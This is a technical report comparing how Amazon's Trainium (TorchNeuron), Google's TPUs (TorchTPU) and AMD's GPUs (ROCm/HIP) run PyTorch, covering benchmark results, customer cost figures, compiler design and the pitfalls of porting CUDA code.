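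AWS reported that its vLLM plug-in for Neuron 2.33 had up to 2.5 times the throughput (tokens per second across all users) of the previous release when serving GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Throughput rose by up to 38% for Qwen3-VL-32B, an Alibaba model that handles images as well as text. Two months earlier, AWS had reported gains of up to 50% for GPT-OSS and 25% for Qwen3-VL with Neuron 2.32. If the gains apply to the same set-up, they multiply, so between July and October throughput grew up to 3.75-fold for GPT-OSS and 1.7-fold for Qwen3-VL.

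These gains came from software. In Neuron 2.33, AWS made `torch.compile` through TorchNeuron the plug-in's default, which may explain part of the improvement. Such a large gain in three months also suggests that the first version of the plug-in used the chip poorly. The gains don't show how Trainium compares with Nvidia's GPUs, because a server that is now 2.5 times as fast could originally have been much slower than a GPU or just as fast.

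AWS says a Trn3 UltraServer, a system of up to 144 Trainium3 chips, has up to 4.4 times the performance of its Trainium2 predecessor. The new system has more than twice as many chips, so the gain per chip is probably closer to twofold. AWS also claims better value than "legacy AI accelerators" but doesn't name any.

### What customers report

Deepgram, the voice AI company, has given the clearest cost figure of any TorchNeuron customer. According to Frontier, it processes roughly 60% more audio per dollar on Trainium than on the GPUs it already used. This doesn't mean that its costs fell by 60%. If $1,000 used to pay for 10,000 hours of audio and now pays for 16,000, the cost per hour falls from 10 cents to 6.25 cents, or by 37.5%. In general:

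```
saving per unit = 1 - 1 / (1 + gain in output per dollar)
```

Le Fil IA's *Comment Deepgram a optimisé son IA vocale à grande échelle* (2026), an AI-written French summary of AWS's own post, reports 11% to 70% more audio per dollar, a saving of 10% to 41% for the same amount of audio. The range is wide, perhaps because Deepgram compared several workloads or kinds of GPU. At the low end, a modest change in rental prices could cancel the saving.

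Deepgram moved its transcription model, Nova-3, to Trainium2 for work such as analysing recorded calls from contact centres. Its engineers started from standard PyTorch code and worked with an AWS team for several months. They first ran the model in eager mode to find operators that fell back to the CPU, and then compiled it. The final version runs eight copies of the model on a trn2.3xlarge, a small server with one Trainium2 chip. The chip has eight cores, so each copy probably has its own core.

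This job suits Trainium well because nobody waits for the result, so Deepgram can group recordings to keep the chip busy, and because a model that fits on one core needs no communication between cores. The gap might also have been smaller if Deepgram's engineers had spent the same months improving the GPU version, with similar help from Nvidia.

Frontier gives no speed or cost figures for Cartesia's voice program. Cartesia was still writing its Trainium kernels, so any early figure would soon have been out of date.

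GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart’s software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) reports the video company Decart's claim that it cut the processing delay in a live-video test on Trainium from 40 to 10 milliseconds. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces one every 33 milliseconds, so the faster version can keep up with live video. The figure covers only one stage of the process, and it is unclear whether the 40 milliseconds refers to a GPU or to an earlier version on Trainium. Amazon agreed to buy Decart's software on 23 November 2026, so the result probably shows what specialists can achieve on the chip, and ordinary PyTorch code may be much slower.

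### An outside trial of the training software

*Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026), published by SemiAnalysis, was the first detailed outside account of TorchNeuron. It describes a couple of weeks of work on Trainium3 racks with TorchNeuron and TorchTitan. Chen and Patel called the experience "great", though they ran into "a couple of bugs".

They tested training because, in their view, Trainium had done well at serving models, with Anthropic as a large user, but had fallen short in research. A company that serves a model runs the same design for months, so engineers have time to tune it. Researchers who train models keep trying new designs and need many more of PyTorch's features to work.

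Chen and Patel were most enthusiastic about Neuron Explorer, Amazon's profiler, which they called "way better" than Nvidia's and AMD's. To show how much detail it records about the chip's activity, they used it to draw a picture of Nafea Bshara, an AWS vice-president. If they are right, developers have less reason to stay with CUDA for Nvidia's profiling tools.

They also praised Amazon's automated testing, which uses up to 80,000 physical cores. If these are NeuronCores, that is 10,000 chips. They wrote that other chipmakers had needed a lot of persuading to give their engineers even a reasonably stable set of test machines. Testing on this scale should help Amazon find faults like those in its compiler before customers do.

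Even so, Chen and Patel judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". Their criticism is somewhat more credible because they liked the product. Their public findings cover how well the software works but include no training speeds. TorchNeuron may make training a model on Trainium3 much easier without making it cheaper than training on an Nvidia GPU.

### The first results beside Nvidia's

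InferenceX, formerly InferenceMAX, is SemiAnalysis's open-source benchmark for running trained models. In August 2026 it added a test that replays the requests of AI coding agents (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026, *AgentX*). An agent sends its whole working history with each request, so inputs are much longer than answers. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first dataset came from 393 real sessions, and that the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The chip can reuse most of its earlier work on this history. Quilici and colleagues report 95% reuse, which would leave about 7,000 new tokens to process in a request of that size.

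Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on 25 November 2026. They are for GLM-5.2/5.3, a 744-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, running on vLLM in a 4-bit number format. At that precision, the parameters alone take up 372 gigabytes, more than two Trainium3 chips can hold. Amazon spread the model's experts over many chips, a method SemiAnalysis credits for the result.

A language model server can handle more users at once if each receives tokens more slowly, so SemiAnalysis compares chips at several speeds per user. The table shows Trainium3's results relative to Nvidia's GB300. The first two columns come from Faisal. The third is the advantage per dollar divided by 2.2, the ratio of the chips' hourly costs, which SemiAnalysis puts at $2.31 for a GB300 and $1.05 for a Trainium3.

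| Tokens per second for each user | Output per dollar (GB300 = 1) | Implied output per chip (GB300 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
| 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports a 4% lead for Trainium3, which matches the best value in the last column. The two perform about equally per chip, and nearly all of Trainium3's advantage comes from its lower cost. The result is still strong for Amazon, because poor software could easily have cancelled out the lower cost.

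Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, also give some credit to the chip's design. In their tests, Trainium3 could use its full memory bandwidth even when moving data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs could not. They wrote that software used to be a "humongous challenge" for Trainium "but now no longer". A month earlier, Chen had co-written the much less favourable assessment of the software's maturity. The two assessments are consistent if the later one refers to serving a well-tuned model and the earlier one to the whole range of work developers do with CUDA.

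Trainium3 takes longer than the GB300 to start answering. EconoTimes reports that nine in ten requests receive their first token within 4.5 seconds on Trainium3 and within 1.8 seconds on the GB300. At 250 tokens per second, a median answer takes less than two seconds to generate, so the initial wait can be the larger part of the response time. Chen and colleagues found Trainium3 "very competitive" on total response time but agreed that the delay before the first token needs to be improved.

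SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* uses an estimate of what a very large cloud company spends to own and run each chip, not a price that a developer can pay. Amazon's customers pay rent, which includes Amazon's profit. If AWS charged twice its cost for Trainium3 and another cloud company charged 1.5 times its cost for the GB300, Trainium3's best advantage in the table would shrink from 2.28 to 1.71. If the two chips rented for the same price, that advantage would almost disappear.

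Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, is ahead of Trainium3 on the same benchmark. According to Nvidia's own figures, which Faisal cites, it produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar. Chen and colleagues also rank Trainium3 above every other chip except Vera Rubin. For a company choosing between new chips, availability and price therefore matter more than Trainium3's lead over the GB300.

These results are only partly independent. SemiAnalysis designed the test and the cost model, but Amazon submitted the Trainium3 results, and SemiAnalysis labels them a preview that may change. According to *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026), Nvidia can respond with new results of its own, as it did after Google's chips appeared on the benchmark. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) relied on the same measurements when they wrote in December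 that Amazon "has finally proven itself".

Ordinary customers may also have trouble reproducing the result. AWS's October release notes don't list GLM among the models its vLLM plug-in supports, so Amazon may have used software it had not yet released. The closest public option is the SGLang preview, which supports GLM-5.2.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

There appears to be no public comparison of training on Trainium3 and on current Nvidia chips. Such a comparison should measure how long each system takes to train a model to a set level of quality, as the industry benchmark MLPerf Training does. Speed per training step is not enough, because a less precise number format can make each step faster but require more steps. A company could run a similar test with its own model by comparing the rental bill for each system when the model reaches a set error on unseen data.

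For serving, both systems should run the same model on the same requests and meet the same limits on time to first token and later generation speed. They can use different number formats if a separate check shows that their answers are equally good. Costs should come from actual rental offers for whole servers with the same contract length, and include the time the chips spend idle or waiting for the compiler.

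Tuning is the hardest factor to keep equal when comparing chips, and it matters most for judging dependence on CUDA. Amazon's engineers worked on both the Deepgram and the AgentX results, but most companies would start by changing the device name in code written for an Nvidia GPU. A useful test would first time that version with `torch.compile`, then give equally skilled teams two weeks to improve it on each chip. The first result would show what speed a developer gets with almost no work, and the second would show how much of the remaining gap a modest effort can close.

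At SemiAnalysis's estimated costs, a Trainium3 chip needs to produce only about 45% as many tokens as a GB300 GPU to match its cost per token. If AWS passed that whole cost advantage on to its customers, the first version of a program moved to Trainium3 could run at half its GPU speed and still cost slightly less.

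## How do Google's TPUs run PyTorch?

Most AI developers wrote their code in PyTorch, which Google's chips, like Amazon's, ran awkwardly. TorchTPU, Google's native PyTorch backend for TPUs, became open source on 20 October 2026, the same day Amazon published TorchNeuron's code.

### The chip and its preferred language

*TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026), Google's first full account of the project, describes the two kinds of core in a TPU. TensorCores multiply large matrices. SparseCores handle scattered memory access, such as fetching a few rows from a very large table. A TensorCore runs a single thread, so unlike a GPU, which has thousands, it can't switch to other work during a delay. Software therefore has to plan the calculation and the movement of data in advance.

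Direct links also connect each chip to its neighbours in a two- or three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. Customers rent a "slice" of this grid. Google's XLA compiler can schedule data exchanges over these links to run while the chips calculate, but only if both the exchanges and the calculations are in the graph it compiles.

JAX, Google's own Python framework, gives XLA large graphs to work with. In JAX, the GELU example looks like this:

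```python
@jax.jit
def layer(x, W, b):
    return jax.nn.gelu(x @ W + b)
```

On the first call, JAX runs the function with placeholders to record its operations, and XLA compiles them together. The function is supposed to depend only on its inputs and change nothing outside itself, so the recorded graph is complete. Ordinary PyTorch code doesn't have to follow this rule, so TorchDynamo sometimes has to break the graph.

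PyTorch users could run models on TPUs with PyTorch/XLA, the lazy-graph software that Amazon also used. Wiley (2020), in *PyTorch / XLA now generally available on Cloud TPUs*, called it "stable and well-supported". Six years later, Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, criticized it because developers had to mark which parts of their code to compile, compilation was very slow, eager mode was missing, and it was late to support PyTorch's newer distributed tools. Google also tried TorchAX, which translates PyTorch operations into JAX. The model-serving software vLLM adopted a plug-in that handled PyTorch and JAX models through one shared path. This made more models available on TPUs, but developers debugging a PyTorch model could get JAX errors.

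### Why Meta helped

Google started TorchTPU in mid-2025 with the PyTorch team at Meta, which created PyTorch. Reuters revealed the project that December. TechInformed's *Google moves to make TPUs feel native to PyTorch*, an account of the Reuters report, quotes a Google Cloud spokesperson on "massive, accelerating demand" for both TPUs and GPUs. Google wants to rent TPUs to outside customers. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that many of these customers build their models in PyTorch.

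Jana van Greunen, Meta's director of PyTorch engineering, said the company "cannot be constrained by a single hardware architecture" (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google open-sourced TorchTPU, so PyTorch on TPUs just got a lot easier*). Meta says it already uses TorchTPU in production for language models, advertising and recommendations. Production use is stronger evidence that TorchTPU works than a pilot project would be, though few other customers can call on the engineers who maintain PyTorch.

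Recommendation models, which use very large tables, suit the TPU well. TorchRec, PyTorch's library for these models, sends the table lookups to the TPU's SparseCores and the matrix arithmetic to its TensorCores. Recommendation models are among the harder ones to move to Trainium because of TorchNeuron's limits on sparse tensors.

Google has also partnered with the makers of serving software, which lets many companies use a chip without writing any code for it. In July 2026, LMSYS (2026) announced a partnership between Google Cloud and RadixArk, a maintainer of SGLang, to add a TorchTPU version of SGLang. Until then, SGLang ran on TPUs only through JAX. Google also worked with Red Hat and IBM on llm-d, which distributes requests among many model servers.

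### Three eager modes

TorchTPU uses PrivateUse1, the same official PyTorch slot as TorchNeuron. A developer installs it with `pip install torch_tpu` and writes `.to("tpu")` where an Nvidia program has `.to("cuda")`. PyTorch then runs operators eagerly in one of three modes:

- **Debug** runs one operator at a time, checks that array positions are valid, and waits for the chip to finish before Python continues. It is slow, but an error appears at the line that caused it.
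- **Strict** also sends operators separately, but Python continues while the chip works. It most closely resembles PyTorch on a GPU.
- **DeferAndFuse**, also called Fused Eager, holds operators back and fuses them into larger programs, much as Amazon's Adaptive Eager Execution does.

van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), in *TorchTPU*, a set of slides from PyTorch's European conference in April, give times for each mode and for `torch.compile`. All figures are in seconds.

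| Model and task | Debug | Strict | DeferAndFuse | `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3 270M, training step | 2.9 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.047 |
| Llama3.2 1B, forward pass | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| Llama3.2 1B, training step | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| Llama3.2 1B, training step on eight TPUs | 48 | 40 | 25 | 25 |

DeferAndFuse is 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as Strict, close to the gain of 50% to more than 100% that Basile and colleagues describe as consistent. Compilation helps the smallest model, Gemma, most. Its training step is nearly 14 times as fast as in Strict mode, probably because small operators finish so quickly that issuing them takes most of the time. On eight TPUs, compilation adds nothing to the gain from DeferAndFuse. The eight-TPU row must involve far more data than the row above it, since each step takes about 30 times as long as the compiled step on one TPU.

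These figures predate the public release by six months and include no GPU results for comparison, but they show how much speed a developer could lose by changing only the device name.

Basile and colleagues wrote that the fused mode, DeferAndFuse, needed no setup. Google Cloud's current documentation, *PyTorch on Cloud TPU*, lists Strict as the default, so developers now have to select DeferAndFuse themselves. Amazon's equivalent is also off by default.

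### How `torch.compile` reaches XLA

With `torch.compile(net, backend="tpu")`, TorchDynamo captures a graph of PyTorch operators, as it does for Trainium. TorchTPU then passes the graph through the same machinery as DeferAndFuse, with the rule "defer everything". It translates the operators into StableHLO, which XLA compiles into a program for the TPU. A cache stores the result for later runs and can share it among many machines.

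Like TorchNeuron, TorchTPU bypasses PyTorch's own compiler, TorchInductor. Van Greunen and colleagues say TorchTPU uses XLA instead because the team could reuse its eager-mode code, Google had tested XLA on TPUs for years, and XLA can overlap communication with calculation.

TorchNeuron's design is very similar to that of Google's TPU software up to StableHLO. From there, Google uses the XLA compiler, which also serves JAX users and Google's own models, while Amazon uses `neuronx-cc`, which it built for its own chips. A fault in XLA is therefore likely to affect many people who want it fixed, including Google's researchers. Much of XLA is open source, but the part that produces TPU code has traditionally been in a closed Google library, so outside developers may wait as long for a fix as they would on Trainium.

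### When the chips run different code

PyTorch usually starts a separate Python process for each device. JAX and PyTorch/XLA run one process per host machine and expect every chip to execute the same program on different data, an arrangement called SPMD (single program, multiple data). Real PyTorch programs often break this rule in small ways:

```python
total = loss_a + loss_b
if rank == 0:
    history = history + total
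dist.all_reduce(total)
```

Every process calculates `total`, and `all_reduce` adds up the results. Only the first process, rank 0, keeps a running history for its log. If TorchTPU deferred and fused all these operations, rank 0 would have a different program from the others, and that program would include the exchange of data. The chips might then wait for one another forever.

TorchTPU avoids this by finishing the calculations before each exchange and putting the exchange in a separate small program. Rank 0 can then do its extra addition safely. However, TorchTPU can't fuse operators across the exchange or overlap calculations with it as freely. Basile and colleagues call this drawback minimal but give no figure for it.

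For large training runs in TorchTitan, PyTorch's training library, Google and Meta instead put the exchanges inside the compiled graph, so XLA can schedule them alongside the calculations. Developers can still use PyTorch's usual tools, including FSDP and DTensor. In a simple example from the April slides, a developer moves a distributed program from GPUs to TPUs by changing three lines: the communication backend, the device label and the call that selects a device. PyTorch/XLA also needed a step marker at the end of the training loop.

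The early scaling results are good. When van Greunen and colleagues increased the number of TPUs from 8 to 256, training throughput for a small Llama model rose from 0.68 to 21.54 batches per second, 99% of a perfect 32-fold increase. By October, Google reported near-linear scaling to 8,192 of its Ironwood chips. Pogorelec also reports that training Qwen 3 8B used up to 52% of the chips' theoretical arithmetic speed. Chen and Patel published no such figure from their trial of TorchNeuron, so the two backends are hard to compare on how well they use their chips in training.

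Google also highlights a result from the company Zenteiq, which used llm-d to raise its daily output on 1,000 older TPUs from 1.47 billion to 5.97 billion tokens. This gain has little to do with TorchTPU. Zenteiq credits the way llm-d sends each request to a server that already holds its context.

### Writing kernels in Pallas

Pallas is Google's language for writing TPU kernels by hand, and it is part of JAX. The kernel that averages two matrices is much shorter than its NKI version. In the form shown in the April slides, it would look like this:

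```python
import torch
from torch_tpu._internal import pallas as pl

@pl.custom_kernel(lambda a, b: torch.empty_like(a))
def average(a_ref, b_ref, out_ref):
    out_ref[...] = (a_ref[...] + b_ref[...]) * 0.5
```

The `lambda` tells PyTorch that the output has the same shape as the first input, `a`. Each `ref` refers to an array in the chip's fast memory, and `[...]` reads or writes all of it. The NKI kernel had to copy every tile in and out explicitly. Pallas can generate those copies, but for matrices too large to fit on the chip, the programmer has to specify the blocks to load. Writing a fast attention kernel still requires detailed knowledge of the TPU.

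Pallas kernels can also send data directly from one chip to another. Developers who don't want to write their own can use Tokamax, Google's library of finished kernels. TorchTPU also accepts functions written in ordinary JAX. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes that this lets teams keep kernels they tuned for TorchAX, but that the kernels remain specific to TPUs.

TorchTPU now supports Helion, which could reduce that dependence. A company could write a kernel in Helion, use the same source for Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and tune it separately for each. Amazon's documentation doesn't describe a way to do this for Trainium. For teams with many custom kernels, this may be the most important difference between TorchTPU and TorchNeuron, although they would need to rewrite their existing CUDA C++ kernels for either one.

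### Changing shapes and slow first runs

Texts of different lengths cause repeated compilation on TPUs, as they do on Trainium. In April, Basile and colleagues listed this among their open problems and proposed "bounded dynamism". The developer would state a maximum length, such as 2,048 tokens, and XLA would build a single program that handles every length up to that limit.

Google's current documentation lists such bounds as a feature of `torch.compile`, though it describes them only as a way to "reduce" recompilation. Amazon's compiler rejects a varying dimension even when it has an upper limit. In the earlier example of texts of 1 to 2,048 tokens, a TPU user might need one program, while a Trainium user pads each text to one of eight lengths. How much calculation this saves depends on whether the program skips the unused positions or processes them and ignores the results.

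Google also planned a library of precompiled kernels for common operators to shorten the first run. Its provisional name, "tpuBLAS", echoes Nvidia's cuBLAS.

Some models are slow on a TPU because they were designed for GPUs. Many use attention heads with 64 values each, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at widths of 128 or 256. A developer can choose a different width for a new model, but changing the width of a finished model means retraining it, because its parameters were trained for the old width. Van Greunen and colleagues also warn about operations whose output size depends on the data, such as `torch.nonzero`, which some mixture-of-experts models use to decide where to send each token.

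Simpson says that changing `"cuda"` to `"tpu"` should make a model run but won't give peak speed. The same is true of Trainium, but Amazon's slogan of a single change and no rewrite doesn't mention it.

### Coverage and release status

For the April slides, the TorchTPU team downloaded 4,315 models from Hugging Face and tried them automatically:

| Outcome | Models |
|---|---|
| Ran on both CPU and TPU | 2,968 |
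| Used an unsupported operator | 289 |
| Hit a bug in TorchTPU | 19 |
| Failed because of the script, the system or the model itself | 1,039 |

Leaving out the last group, about 91% of the models ran. Just 14 missing operators accounted for all 289 unsupported models, so a few weeks of work on the right operators could help hundreds of models. By October, the team had added support for about 450 operators and reported that the 5,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models ran without changes. Amazon has not made as broad a public claim for TorchNeuron, but Amazon and Hugging Face publish a result and a script for each model they list, so their evidence is easier to check.

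Google has an advantage in serving language models. Most models in its vLLM and SGLang backends use their standard PyTorch definitions and call Pallas kernels only for the heaviest calculations. Amazon's vLLM plug-in has its own implementation of each model, so a new model will probably take longer to arrive on Trainium. SemiAnalysis used TorchTPU and vLLM to run Qwen3.5 397B for its preview results on Google's newest chip. Amazon's submission used GLM, so we can't tell from these results which chip serves models more cheaply.

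TorchTPU was still in private beta in September 2026. Human Coders News' *Google open-source TorchTPU, un back end PyTorch natif pour les TPU* (2026) lists version 0.2.0 in late October, for Python 3.11 and above. Google labels only some related tools as previews, including AI coding agents for TPU work and support for VeRL, a reinforcement learning library, whereas Amazon calls all of TorchNeuron a beta. The low version number and Simpson's description of TorchTPU as in "active development" suggest that TorchTPU and TorchNeuron may be closer in maturity than their labels imply. The source code is free in Google's public repository, and a company that plans to redistribute it should check the licence terms there first.

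PyTorch announced in May that TorchTPU, once public, would replace PyTorch/XLA. TPU users therefore face a migration much like the one Amazon has required of its Trainium customers.

Developers rent TPUs from Google Cloud and Trainium chips from AWS. A firm that already stores its data with one cloud company needs a second contract, and usually a copy of the data, to try the other's chip. For many firms, this will decide which backend they test first, regardless of which compiler is better.

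Amazon has gained some of Google's expertise as well: SemiAnalysis reports that it hired the leader of Google's effort to run PyTorch on TPUs.

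## How does AMD's ROCm run PyTorch, and how do the three compare?

Unlike Amazon and Google, AMD has made its software platform, ROCm, resemble CUDA. AMD is Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, and its GPUs work much like Nvidia's, so a developer who moves to AMD can keep most of the code written for Nvidia, including many custom kernels.

AMD released the first version of ROCm in April 2016, mainly for scientific computing, according to its *ROCm 10.0*. AMD's recent AI chips are the MI300X (2023), the MI355X (2025) and the MI455X (2026).

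### A PyTorch device that keeps Nvidia's name

On an AMD GPU, the PyTorch device is still "cuda". PyTorch's *HIP (ROCm) semantics* (2021) explains that AMD's version reuses the `torch.cuda` commands so that existing code needs little or no change. A training program with `.to("cuda")` runs on either company's GPUs, and `torch.cuda.is_available()` returns `True` on both. PyTorch rejects "rocm" and "hip" as device names. To train on many chips, the developer still specifies "nccl", the name of Nvidia's communication library, and gets AMD's counterpart, RCCL.

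A program that has to know whose GPU it is using can check the version:

```python
if torch.cuda.is_available() and torch.version.hip:
    print("AMD GPU")
elif torch.cuda.is_available() and torch.version.cuda:
    print("Nvidia GPU")
```

AMD reuses PyTorch's CUDA code as well as its CUDA names. AMD's *PyTorch compatibility* (2026) describes tooling inside PyTorch that generates AMD source code from the CUDA code. When someone adds a CUDA kernel for a new operator, AMD can often get its own version from the same file, so gaps like TorchNeuron's are much less of a problem on AMD.

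`torch.compile` also works as it does on Nvidia GPUs, through TorchInductor and Triton. The developer doesn't have to name a backend or keep input sizes fixed. AMD also benefits when PyTorch's developers improve TorchInductor. PyTorch's built-in attention operator uses Triton too, through AOTriton, an AMD library of precompiled kernels.

On an Nvidia GPU, some PyTorch kernels check their inputs and stop with an error if, for example, a token number is outside the model's vocabulary. PyTorch's AMD build turns these checks off because they slow it down, so the same mistake may go unnoticed. Turning them back on requires recompiling PyTorch. The MI300X also rounds differently from Nvidia's chips in TF32, a reduced-precision format for matrix multiplication, so results may not match exactly.

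### Turning CUDA into HIP

HIP is AMD's dialect of C++ for writing GPU programs. The CUDA kernel that averaged two arrays in the earlier example is already valid HIP. Only the code around it changes. In CUDA, a program might reserve GPU memory, copy an array into it, start the kernel and wait for the result like this:

```cpp
#include <cuda_runtime.h>

cudaMalloc(&gpu_x, bytes);
cudaMemcpy(gpu_x, x, bytes, cudaMemcpyHostToDevice);
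average<<<blocks, 256>>>(gpu_x, gpu_y, gpu_out, n);
cudaDeviceSynchronize();
```

The HIP form is almost the same:

```cpp
#include <hip/hip_runtime.h>

hipMalloc(&gpu_x, bytes);
hipMemcpy(gpu_x, x, bytes, hipMemcpyHostToDevice);
average<<<blocks, 256>>>(gpu_x, gpu_y, gpu_out, n);
hipDeviceSynchronize();
```

AMD supplies two tools that make these replacements automatically. According to AMD's *Porting CUDA code to HIP*, `hipify-perl` matches patterns in the text, so it is easy to set up and works even on code with errors. `hipify-clang` analyses the program's structure as a compiler does, which makes it more powerful, but it needs correct code and an installed copy of CUDA. AMD's *HIPIFY documentation* also lists a related translator, `hipify_torch`. PyTorch can run such a translation when it builds a developer's CUDA extension, so developers can move some custom operators to AMD without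 editing them by hand.

Both tools can scan a project first and report how much they would change. In AMD's example, a scan of a 512-line Nvidia sample program that filters images found 15 names to replace and gave no warnings. The same program would need new kernels on Trainium or a TPU. A sample program is an easy case, however, because it is written to be simple.

### What does not carry over

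*Porting Applications to HIP*, an older set of training slides hosted by the Swedish supercomputing centre ENCCS, warns that the hipify tools don't run the converted program or check its results. The tools don't convert the program's build scripts either.

They also can't translate inline PTX. PTX is Nvidia's low-level instruction language, and programmers write pieces of it inside CUDA kernels to use features that ordinary C++ doesn't expose, such as the newest matrix instructions. Programmers have to replace each piece by hand. *Inline PTX support* describes an alternative, the outside compiler SCALE, which converts PTX for other companies' GPUs. SCALE still warns about instructions that depend on the size of a thread group, so some edits may remain.

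Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps, while AMD's data-centre chips up to the MI355X use groups of 64. Suppose a kernel adds up the values in a warp by having each thread add the value 16 places along, then 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first thread ends up with the total of 32 values, which is the whole group on Nvidia's chips but only half of it on AMD's. A kernel that keeps one total per group therefore leaves out half the values on AMD's chips without raising an error. The programmer has to notice the mistake and change the first step to half the actual group size.

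Performance settings can also change their meaning. In CUDA, `__launch_bounds__(256, 2)` tells the compiler to expect up to 256 threads in a block and at least two blocks on each processor. HIP has a setting of the same name, but its second number counts warps on each smaller execution unit. By AMD's formula, the equivalent value on an MI300X is:

```
(2 blocks * 256 threads) / (64 threads per warp * 2) = 4
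```

A programmer who leaves the 2 in place gets a kernel that compiles and gives the right answer but may run more slowly.

The matrix units differ more. According to *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026), each generation of Nvidia chips performs larger multiplications in one instruction. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, two processors can work together on one multiplication. AMD mostly uses small 16-by-16 tiles. A FlashAttention kernel built around Nvidia's large multiplications must therefore be redesigned for AMD, even though both versions use similar C++.

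Number formats can be an obstacle even without custom kernels. In Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, every 16 numbers share a scale factor, while in MXFP4, the 4-bit format AMD adopted, every 32 do. The MI355X handles only MXFP4 directly, so a developer has to convert a model that comes in NVFP4 and should check its accuracy afterwards. The MI455X supports both formats.

Nvidia's closed libraries can't run on AMD GPUs. The hipify tools can replace a call to cuBLAS with a call to AMD's hipBLAS, but AMD has to write the library behind that call and keep it fast. Most CUDA libraries now have an AMD counterpart. The quality of those counterparts was the main problem in ROCm's early years as an AI platform.

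### The record in 2024

AMD's MI300X had better specifications than Nvidia's H100. It could perform up to 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100, and had 192 GB of memory, compared with 80 GB. *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1* (Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen, 2024) reports on five months of testing whether developers could get the MI300X's specified speed in practice.

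In matrix multiplications from the training of a Llama model, Nvidia's H100 reached about 720 trillion operations per second, 73% of its advertised speed. AMD's MI300X reached about 620 trillion, or 47% of its advertised speed. In 8-bit arithmetic, the MI300X was 22% slower than the H100.

Even these figures overstated AMD's performance, because they relied on a custom software image from one of its principal engineers, which took about five hours to build. With the public version of PyTorch on AMD's chips, the testers had to work around faults on most of their benchmarks. The Nvidia results came from standard software, and the testers hit no Nvidia bugs. On models such as Mistral 7B, whose attention pattern AMD's software handled poorly, Nvidia's chips were more than 2.5 times as fast.

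ROCm's imitation of CUDA can hide performance bugs. PyTorch has two common ways to multiply matrices, `torch.matmul` and `F.linear`, and most models use `F.linear`. AMD had two matrix libraries, and for several months `F.linear` called the slower one. Programs still ran correctly and without edits, so developers who didn't measure their speed had no reason to suspect a problem.

Patel and colleagues blamed too little testing more than the chip itself. The team responsible for RCCL had steady access to fewer than 32 MI300X chips, while hundreds of Nvidia GPUs ran PyTorch's automated tests. With an unfinished version of AMD's software from late December, the MI300X beat the H100 and H200 on two Llama tests in 16-bit arithmetic. But most customers install the stable release, so that result was of little use to them at the time.

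### What changed by late 2026

AMD's software effort sped up after that report, according to *AMD 2.0* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025). In September 2025, ROCm 7.0.0 added support for the MI350X and MI355X (AMD, *ROCm 7.0.0 release notes*, 2025). In 2026, AMD's *ROCm 7.14* put a new automated build system into production, and the next major version, ROCm 10.0, followed in August. AMD now plans a release about every six weeks.

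AMD's *ROCm Core SDK 10.2.0 release notes* (2026), dated 18 November, list support for PyTorch 2.15, one version ahead of TorchNeuron's October beta. In late 2024, AMD's prebuilt software images still used an eight-month-old version of PyTorch.

AMD says it has also extended PyTorch's automated tests to three generations of its chips, the MI200, MI300 and MI350 series. Coverage matters most in gating tests, where a failure stops a faulty change from entering the software. In June 2026, vLLM added AMD gating tests in eight major groups, including attention and the accuracy of small models.

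AMD had hoped to match at least 90% of vLLM's gating tests for CUDA by its annual AI event in July. Shan and colleagues report that it was making good progress until its managers took machines away from the vLLM team. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X chips for its developers that month, but its total would still be less than a tenth of what Nvidia's engineers have. Amazon's large test system may give TorchNeuron an advantage here despite its late start.

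PyTorch support was thinnest for AMD's newest chip, the MI455X. Code for the chip entered AMD's version of PyTorch in mid-July without automated tests on that hardware, and some of the most important fast paths were missing or produced errors. The November release notes mention the chip's design in several library and profiling updates, so work has continued.

Even gated tests can miss errors that appear only under particular conditions. In July, SemiAnalysis reported a fault in SGLang when running DeepSeek-R1 on AMD chips with the model's experts spread over several GPUs. At 64 simultaneous requests, the model answered about 80% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 94% at every other load. An earlier fault in the same path had reduced the score to zero, though the answers still read fluently. AMD had fixed that fault but declined to prioritize the smaller one.

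### Recent speed figures

AMD claims that ROCm 10 is 3.3 times as fast as ROCm 7 at running models and 2.4 times as fast at training them, according to StorageReview's *AMD ROCm 10 arrives with ROCm AI GA*. AMD's notes on the test set-up suggest that version 10 accounts for only part of the speedup in running models. For two of the three models tested, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the newer software images have ROCm 7.2 in their names. For GLM-5, AMD also switched from SGLang to its own serving engine, ATOM. The gain probably reflects several months of work on serving software and kernels, which customers could have used without waiting for ROCm 10.

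Outside measurements show similar gains. In March 2026, SemiAnalysis found that fixes to vLLM and AMD's kernel library had, in under 30 days, made the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.5 up to 18 times as fast for each user. A gain that large also means the first version was very slow. Shan and colleagues report that AMD had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on another model, MiniMax M3, again with ATOM. They had criticised ATOM for lacking features that companies need in production, such as moving stored context out of GPU memory when space runs short.

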